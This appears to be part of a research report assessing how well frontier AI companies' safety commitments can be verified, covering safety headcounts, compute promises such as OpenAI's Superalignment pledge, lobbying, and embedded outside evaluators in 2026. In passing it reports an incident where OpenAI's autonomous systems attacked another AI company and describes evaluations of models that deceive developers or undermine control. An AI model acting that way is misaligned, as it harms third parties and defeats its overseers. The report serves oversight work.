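In March 2026, Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson published a "rough estimate" of the number of safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on the column, the estimate was about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. These figures are second-hand, and according to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and the column does not define a safety role.

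The average hides large differences between companies. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but does not establish that Olson's total includes those numbers. If it does, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have about 170 safety staff between them.

Including or excluding a single team could change the estimate considerably. In early 2024, Google had a trust and safety team of about 250 people that was not part of Google DeepMind. If Olson left that team out, adding it would raise the four companies' share from 3.4 to about 5.5 percent.

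A narrower independent tally from September 2025, based on public information and some guesswork, listed 15 full-time technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. The figure of 200 for OpenAI is about 13 times as high. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety researchers in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from different definitions and the guesswork.

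The total number of employees is uncertain too. The research group Epoch AI has estimated staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic because reports are sporadic. An earlier column by Olson, reproduced in part in englundmacro's blog post *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), gave Anthropic roughly 2,000 employees. A month later, another blog post, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), put the number at about 1,500. A team of 60 would be 3 percent of the first total and 4 percent of the second.

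Olson's broad point probably holds despite these problems. Even if the true number of safety staff were three times the estimate, they would be only about a tenth of the workforce. But the estimate is too rough to rank the companies or to show whether any of them hired more safety staff in response to pressure.

### What companies told the AI Safety Index

In the survey for its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to name any teams that focused mainly on technical safety research, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. It asked companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

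| Company | Teams named | Full-time technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects, under the heads of Safety Systems and Alignment | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No reply printed | No number |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | No number |
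| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |

Z.ai, the only company to give a number for its safety staff, described its Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It may therefore have counted people who don't do the kind of research the institute asked about.

The blank for Google DeepMind certainly doesn't mean that the company has no safety researchers, and it doesn't prove that the company refused to answer. Google DeepMind answered other questions in the survey, and the table appears to have at least one printing error, since the row above gives the same answer about Google's Gemini model under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

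For companies that did not answer the survey, the institute's reviewers relied on other evidence. They found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI and described Alibaba's safety work as split between the team behind its Qwen models and a company security team.

Team names let outsiders follow up later by asking what happened to a team that disappears from the list. But they are weak evidence of effort, because OpenAI's "Automating Alignment" team could have three people or fifty, and a company making a symbolic response could name a team as easily as any other company.

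### Counting publications

Published research has an advantage over headcount because it shows that work was done and outsiders can read it and judge its quality. One analyst compared the published research of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, which began in 2023.

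The analyst used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety research if its safety probability was above one half. The analyst then estimated how each company's share of safety items had changed over time. OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell clearly, which was surprising given Anthropic's reputation. But the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data do not support a firm ranking.

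The analyst warned against comparing blogs with an index of papers. A company chooses a few items to promote on its blog, whereas an index can include almost everything its researchers publish. Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the share of its research devoted to safety even if it works as hard on Gemini's safety as its competitors do on that of their own models.

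Anthropic's decline may be partly an error in the data. The collection left out the company's separate alignment blog, and a reader listed 15 missing items, many of them from 2025. If 40 of the 86 posts (47 percent) were about safety, adding 15 safety posts would raise the share to 55 of 101 (54 percent), with most of the increase in the latest year. OpenAI started its own alignment blog in December 2025, so future counts could leave out its posts in the same way.

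Even a complete collection of a company's publications would leave out its unpublished research, so it couldn't show what share of the company's research is about safety. AI developers rarely publish research that would help competitors build more capable models, but they have less reason to keep safety research secret. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes all the safety projects and 20 of the capability projects. Safety makes up 50 percent of its publications but only 20 percent of its research. If the company then stops publishing capability research, the safety share of its publications rises to 100 percent, although its research hasn't changed.

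Published safety research is therefore better evidence of what a company has done than of its priorities. A researcher could instead count substantial safety papers each year, weight them by the number of authors from the company, and check a sample of the classifications by hand. That would avoid the misleading denominator, though a company that does good safety work it does not publish would still score too low.

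### What vacancies add

Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open roles at leading AI developers in early March. Over the previous year, the share of vacancies in sales and related work had risen from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 percent of vacancies at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

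The analysis has no separate category for safety. Some of the vacancies in research were presumably for safety work, as were some in engineering, security or policy. The research share is therefore neither an estimate of safety hiring nor an upper limit on it.

The shares also don't measure how many jobs a company is advertising. OpenAI's 21 vacancies for designing its own chips made up 3 percent of its total, so it was advertising roughly 700 jobs, about 50 of them in research. If a company had 300 vacancies one year and 700 the next, and research fell from 20 to 12 percent of them, its research vacancies would still rise from 60 to 84.

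A job advertisement is also only a plan to hire. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to ten hires or none, and that 20 vacancies could mean a growing team or one that doesn't exist yet. Companies have left announced buyback programmes unfinished and may also leave safety vacancies unfilled, so the hiring needs to be checked later. A researcher could save the advertisements and look for the new employees a year later in staff profiles or the author lists of papers.

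Safety staff can become a smaller share of a company's workforce without any cuts if the rest of the company grows. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If it had 200 safety staff in March and hired no more safety staff, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 percent. It would need to add about 155 to keep the share the same.

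### Departures and closed teams

Resignations can reveal problems that a company would not disclose. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Intelligibberish. Axios' *AI+* (2026), apparently describing the same resignation, reported that one of his reasons was to write poetry. People often leave for several reasons, and a public letter may emphasise only some of them.

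A company with 200 safety staff and ordinary annual turnover of 15 percent would lose 30 a year even if they were all satisfied with its safety work. If two of the 30 leave with a warning, journalists are more likely to report on them than on the 28 who leave quietly or the people who replace them. Departures are stronger evidence if safety staff leave at a higher rate than similar employees elsewhere in the company, or if several people independently describe the same broken promise.

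Some people who resign over safety concerns did not work on safety. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because of concern that AI could cause human extinction. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The resignation is evidence of how one insider saw the risks, but it did not reduce Anthropic's safety headcount. It slightly raised the share of employees working on safety, because the company had one fewer employee in total.

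When a company closes a safety team, the loss of safety staff depends on where the team's members go. OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to Intelligibberish. The team was supposed to ensure that the company's work benefited humanity. OpenAI moved its members to other jobs, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. A count of people on named safety teams would fall by seven, but the actual loss could be smaller if some continued the same work elsewhere. If only technical safety work counts, the loss could even be zero, depending on what the team did.

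### Why headcount can mislead

A company that takes safety seriously may have few people with "safety" in their job titles. If every product engineer has to test for misuse and fix what the tests find, they may do this work better than a separate department would. But a company with no safety team can also use this as an excuse. A company that makes this claim should be able to show that its engineers spend time on these tasks and that the tests have changed its products.

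Automation makes headcount a less reliable measure of safety work. If AI systems can run experiments and search for dangerous behaviour, ten researchers may do what once took fifty, so a falling headcount may not mean less effort. The effort would then show up in the computing power available to safety researchers. OpenAI's "Automating Alignment" suggests that the company is at least working towards this kind of automation.

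Relabelling causes the opposite error. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer and easier to sell, so a company could call many of the people who do this work safety staff without changing anyone's job. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers the raters prefer. The institute's survey places this technique under immediate product safety.

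The number of safety staff also does not measure their authority. Doubling the number of people who advise on risks would not give them more power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends removing that ability.

For these reasons, a single headcount figure is unreliable for comparing companies. It is more reliable for tracking one company over time, provided the company keeps its definition of safety staff the same and reports transfers between teams.

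### A disclosure that outsiders could compare

A useful disclosure would count each person once, as the institute does, and give a separate number for each kind of work so that readers could apply their own definition. It would also report the company's total staff and technical staff on the same date, and list contractors separately, because many moderators may not be employees. The table shows what the invented company might report for one year.

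| Type of work | Start of year | Hired | Left | Moved from other teams | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 60 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 57 |
| Testing and filters | 120 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 200 |
| Moderation and security | 220 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 230 |
| Total | 400 | 62 | 45 | 70 | 487 |

The company could announce that its safety staff had grown by 22 percent, but the table shows that 70 of the 87 additional people came from other teams and that the number of alignment and interpretability researchers fell. The transfers could be a real change or a new label for old jobs. Comparing what a random sample of the 70 worked on before and after the move could settle this.

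## Computing power, research budgets and lobbying

Safety researchers at an AI developer need computing power as well as colleagues, because most of their experiments involve training or running large models. Other teams want the same chips to build the next model or serve paying customers. A company can call an engineer a safety engineer without taking resources from other work, but giving chips to a safety team leaves fewer for other teams.

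GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, are in tight supply, and their hourly price has risen by about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It also reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue.

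Promising computing power costs a company much less than providing it. A company that wants only good publicity can get it from the announcement, so it has little reason to provide the computing power unless someone checks. A company that wants the research has a reason to provide it anyway, because it gets results in return.

### What a share of computing power means

An allocation is a fraction measured over a period:

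safety share = computing power used for safety / total computing power

When a company promises a share of its computing power to safety, the size of that share depends on which work counts as safety and what total it is measured against. The total could be everything the company uses or only what it uses for research, and it could be fixed on the day of the promise or grow with the company. It could also include capacity that the company has ordered but not received. Including ordered capacity would matter a great deal for Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) puts its future commitments for computing power at about $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure. On either figure, a fifth of what Anthropic has contracted for would be many times what it spends in a year.

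A safety team's measured share of computing resources also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Suppose a company has 10,000 old chips and 40,000 new ones that are three times as fast. If it gives its safety team all the old chips, the team has 20 percent of the chips but only 7.7 percent of the computing power.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the following four years. It called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said this effort was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

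OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned, and folded its work into the company's wider research (Goldman, 2024, citing Bloomberg). Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work.

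According to these sources, OpenAI reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

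Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, supported part of this account under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which deprived the team of its most influential advocate, Ilya Sutskever, but another said it had existed from the start.

A refused request is weaker evidence during a shortage, because managers have to refuse many teams. Kahn does not report how often other teams' requests were refused. If OpenAI had approved 70 percent of requests from product teams and 10 percent from the safety team, the difference would show its priorities more clearly than refusals to one team. But the refusals still count against the company, because its promise was supposed to protect safety research from this competition.

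Five U.S. senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI would honour the commitment and, if not, what share of its computing resources went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise to devote at least 20 percent of the resources it had secured to AI safety over several years, and that the promise had always covered the whole company, "not just a specific team". In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman also described the 20 percent as being for safety efforts across the company.

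OpenAI's reply is partly right, because the original announcement did not reserve all the computing power for one team. But OpenAI did reserve it for the problem of superintelligence, which the announcement distinguished from the safety of current products. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI gave no figure and described the promise as one about "AI safety", which allowed it to count work it was already doing.

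### Four readings of one promise

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and the rest in the fourth. The table shows what each reading would require if the company's computing power tripled every year. The "original stock" is the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and each percentage is a share of what the company would have that year.

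| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of everything the company has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 percent of the original stock, throughout | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 percent of the original stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 percent of the original stock for three years, then 17 percent | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

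The most generous reading of the promise requires 40 times as much computing power as the least generous. Many people understood the promise in the most generous sense, although the words "secured to date" rule it out.

Tripling is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the original stock was 100,000, a fifth of it (20,000) was 5 percent of the total by the end of 2024 and about 1.2 percent by the end of 2025. The starting figure could be lower, because the promise came in July and the estimate is for the end of the year, or higher, if "secured" included chips on order.

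Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz discussed their reporting in the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). If other teams contributed little, 1 to 2 percent in the first year fits only the last row of the table.

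On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 and could still keep its promise by using less than 1 percent of its computing power in the final year, so nobody outside the company can prove that it has broken the literal promise. There is better evidence that its response was symbolic as of May 2024, when it closed the team. By then it had gained attention by promising a large amount of computing power, but it had not given its main team anything near that amount and had set no schedule for doing so later.

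### What outsiders can estimate

Data on spending is easier to find than data on chip use. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and the documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
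|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing power for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included under staff | 27% | 15% |

The breakdown has no row for safety. Safety experiments would mostly fall under research and development, so their share of Anthropic's spending could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 42 percent. The row for running models could also include some safety work, such as a second model that checks users' requests for signs of misuse.

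Changes in total safety spending don't help either. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a company's total spending grew fourfold a year, it could double its safety budget every year and safety's share would still halve each year.

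### Anthropic's registration statement

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the registration statement that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company can sell shares to the American public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of the year went to research and development, while an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

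This is better evidence than the press reports behind Epoch AI's estimate, but the split between research and customers doesn't show how much of the research was about safety. If Anthropic had spent $200 million on computing power for safety and then doubled that amount, its total bill would have risen by about 2 percent. An outsider could not tell that increase from the cost of a few more training runs.

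The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty sets no minimum for safety spending, so a company could meet it with either a large or a small safety budget.

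Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact when it took effect, or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they took reasonable care to check the statement. If Anthropic reported its spending on safety research in a registration statement, the figure would therefore deserve more trust than the same figure in a blog post.

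However, a company can be liable for false statements in the document even though the regulator has not verified them. The cover warns that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. The threat of a lawsuit also affects specific statements much more than vague ones, since courts often dismiss general expressions of good intent as too imprecise for investors to rely on. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to describe its commitment to safety warmly but leave out how much it spends. The law protects people who bought shares, so a member of the public who is worried about AI cannot sue the company for spending too little on safety.

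Companies may also play down safety spending to investors. From a close reading of the company's filing, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits Brandtner's finding that some nonprofit organisations hid practices their audience might not like. A researcher who compared only the filing with the budget could find a company doing more than it claimed, the opposite of the usual gap.

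None of these spending breakdowns gives a safety share that a reader could compare with OpenAI's 20 percent. A developer could publish such a share without revealing the design of its models. It would need to state the total chip-hours it used in a quarter, adjusted for chip speed, and the hours that went to each kind of safety work. It could also report how many requests for extra capacity it received from safety teams and from other teams, and how many it approved.

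### Lobbying as a second record

When executives say publicly that they support regulation, lobbying records and letters to legislators can show what they ask for while a bill is being considered. In the United States, federal lobbyists must file quarterly reports that list their spending or income and the bills they discussed. They do not have to disclose which side they took, so researchers have to combine the reports with letters, testimony and proposed amendments.

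California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and hire outside auditors for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

| Company | Public support for regulation | Federal lobbying in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman proposed a federal licensing agency in May 2023 | $1.76 million | Opposed | Congress should set the rules, and a state law could drive talent out of California |
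| Anthropic | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in July 2023 | $720,000 | Asked for changes, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | The first version punished companies before any harm had occurred |
| Meta | Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2023 that Congress should support innovation and safeguards | $24.4 million | Opposed | Developers would stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what others did with them |

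The spending column is the least informative. Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including privacy and competition law, and none of the three figures covers lobbying in California. The sums are also so small by the industry's standards that, unlike spending on computing power, they are weak evidence of a company's priorities. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $1.8 million an hour, so its federal lobbying budget for 2024 would have paid for about one hour of it.

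The positions companies take on bills are more useful evidence, but opposing one bill doesn't prove that a company's support for regulation is insincere. A company may want federal rules and still think a state bill is badly written. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision, and that leaving California would not avoid the law because it would apply to any company doing business there.

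OpenAI's explanation can be tested against its later requests to the federal government. If it opposed SB 1047 because it wanted Congress to act, it should have supported binding federal rules. In March 2025 it instead proposed exempting companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, although the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023 could have required similar approval. Altman may have changed his mind, but the later proposals make OpenAI's 2024 explanation look weaker.

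Anthropic's record is closer to its public statements, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The company gave SB 1047 qualified support only after legislators had weakened the bill, partly at Anthropic's request. In 2025 it endorsed a narrower California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law would require less change from it than from a competitor that had none. It did accept a real constraint, since it can no longer drop that framework whenever it likes.

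Campaign contributions are also on record, and the sums can be larger than those spent on lobbying. In August 2025, a political group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its backers. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That was nearly 28 times what it had spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

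Brockman contributed his own money, so it would not appear in OpenAI's lobbying reports and does not prove that the company shares his view. Leaving it out would still be a mistake, because it shows what one of the company's most senior executives wants from legislators. A researcher can include it without attributing it to OpenAI by listing company and executive contributions separately.

### Research that serves safety and the product

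Even with a complete budget, it would be hard to separate safety spending from other spending, because much safety research also makes models more useful. In 2023, for example, OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback as a current method for aligning AI, but it also helped make chatbots a commercial success. The Superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could probably do other research as well.

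OpenAI's leaders have presented this overlap as a strength. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". The case for this is reasonable, since researchers who work alongside product teams can test their ideas on the newest models and see them put to use. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* took this possibility seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. But once a company has merged the teams, outsiders have no separate safety budget to track. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which makes the boundary even less clear.

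One way to assess a safety project is to ask whether the company would have funded it even if it had no effect on safety. A project the product team would have wanted anyway may still reduce risk, but funding it is weak evidence that the company gave anything up. Reviewers will disagree about individual projects, so a developer should report a range. For example, if 3 percent of its research computing power goes to safety work with no likely commercial use and 12 percent goes to work that serves both safety and commercial purposes, its safety share is between 3 and 15 percent.

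A shortage can change the broad and narrow shares by very different amounts. If this company has to cut 10 units and takes 2 from the purely safety work and 8 from non-safety work, the broad share falls only from 15 to 14.4 percent, while the narrow share falls from 3 to 1.1 percent. The company could truthfully announce that it had protected its safety research, even though it had cut two-thirds of the work that only a concern for safety would lead it to fund.

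## Access given to outside evaluators

Outsiders can't check a developer's figures for safety staff or computing power unless the company gives them access. Most leading AI developers say they work with outside evaluators, organisations that test their models or review their safety practices. But a company can truthfully say this whether it lets a contractor question a finished chatbot for three days or gives a team desks, laptops and months to investigate. The six questions in the table make the claim specific enough to check.

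| Question | Little access | Much access |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | One contractor with a fixed task | Several organisations that choose their own questions |
| Who pays? | The company | A shared fund or the public |
| Which version do they see? | The public product | Unfinished versions, and versions without safeguards |
| For how long? | Days | Months |
| When? | Just before public release | Before employees start using the model |
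| Who decides what to publish? | The company, which writes a summary | The evaluator, who leaves out only genuine secrets |

The version of a model that evaluators can test matters because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. The public product is usually the final checkpoint, the last copy of the model saved during training, plus filters that block dangerous requests and answers. An evaluator who asks the public product how to make a pathogen may get a refusal and learn nothing about whether the model could give instructions without the safeguards. Evaluators therefore want the filters switched off, or a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Some also want to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its answer.

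When evaluators get access matters because developers use models internally before releasing them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, and the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. As an evaluator, Apollo has an interest in wider access, but that does not weaken its argument about timing.

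### What companies told the AI Safety Index about testing

In the survey for its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about outside testing of their most capable public model. Z.ai said it had commissioned none. The table shows the other four companies' replies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the US and UK government institutes and others | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI and four others |
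| Payment | Free use of its models; no financial ties to METR or the government institutes | No reply printed | Pays evaluators | No reply printed |
| Version | Helpful-only, with chain of thought if needed | No reply printed | Filters off in the tester's field | Helpful-only |
| Limits on queries | Higher than the public's, but capped | No reply printed | Higher than the public's, but capped | Higher than the public's, but capped |
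| Publication | Varies; OpenAI has the final say over its own reports | By evaluators after company review, and in a company summary | In a company summary | No reply printed |

Four of the five companies that answered the survey said they had commissioned outside tests, so that claim alone does little to distinguish them. The length and timing of the access are more useful. OpenAI and one other company said the longest continuous access they gave any evaluator was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also said outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of its own teams had begun to use the model, while one other company said its outside tests came first.

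OpenAI's replies on publication show why a yes-or-no indicator of whether evaluators "may publish independently" would probably mislead outsiders. Evaluators can publish what they like about a model after its release if they test the public version, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release.

The length or absence of an answer doesn't prove how much access a company gave. The index also marked all nine companies "Not Mentioned" for independent reviews of their own safety evaluations, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had by then published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The index may have left these reviews out because its entries were based on each company's newest flagship model.

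### The pledges of September 2026

Details of the Hugging Face incident alarmed many people in the field in the summer of 2026. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 12 September Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

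The accord is easier to keep than the promise of employee-like access. Judging by OpenAI's survey replies, its existing work with METR, Apollo Research and others would probably have satisfied the accord on the day the company signed. "Employee-like access" is also vague, because a salesperson and a senior researcher can see very different things. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is more specific, describing embedded evaluators as people who work inside the company, observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees.

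On 22 September, OpenAI also published four areas for evaluators to test and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but without a deadline it would let a company delay bad news indefinitely.

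The next table compares what the two companies pledged with what they had arranged by late November.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Employee-like access | Employee-like access |
| Arrangement announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also engaged | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access to systems | Six METR staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk team does | Selected models, data and records, agreed separately with each evaluator |
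| Control over publication | No veto over METR's risk analysis, but a right to redact | A right to request redactions, with further limits for some evaluators |
| First public report | 5 November, with much of the evidence redacted | Still to come |

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the pledge on access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company gave six METR evaluators company hardware, a workspace, and access to tools and systems almost equal to that of its risk assessment team. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions. Both articles describe Anthropic's announcement, so they do not independently confirm it.

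METR's first report from this level of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is better evidence. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

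A right to redact evidence is weaker than a veto over conclusions, but it still limits what readers can check. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. In this case it is a lot, because METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

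Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture was much less definite than the METR arrangement. When Anthropic announced it on 18 September, the company said that many details of embedded evaluation were still undecided and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A researcher should score it separately and wait for published work.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots with different terms. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. That is up to 24 person-months of work, far more than one evaluator could do in the two to three weeks OpenAI reported in the survey.

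In a smaller pilot, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their chains of thought. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is strong evidence that OpenAI had not yet met its pledge, because Transluce knows what access it was given and has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

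The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same verdict on the whole programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI had acted without anyone forcing it to. He accepted that the programme plausibly met the White House accord, which OpenAI cited, but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. He took that omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, though he hoped he was wrong.

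Other critics objected to particular restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which might deter someone who wants to report a problem privately.

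Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says the company skipped a planned safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no record of the test exists, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company control over some of the evidence about its own conduct.

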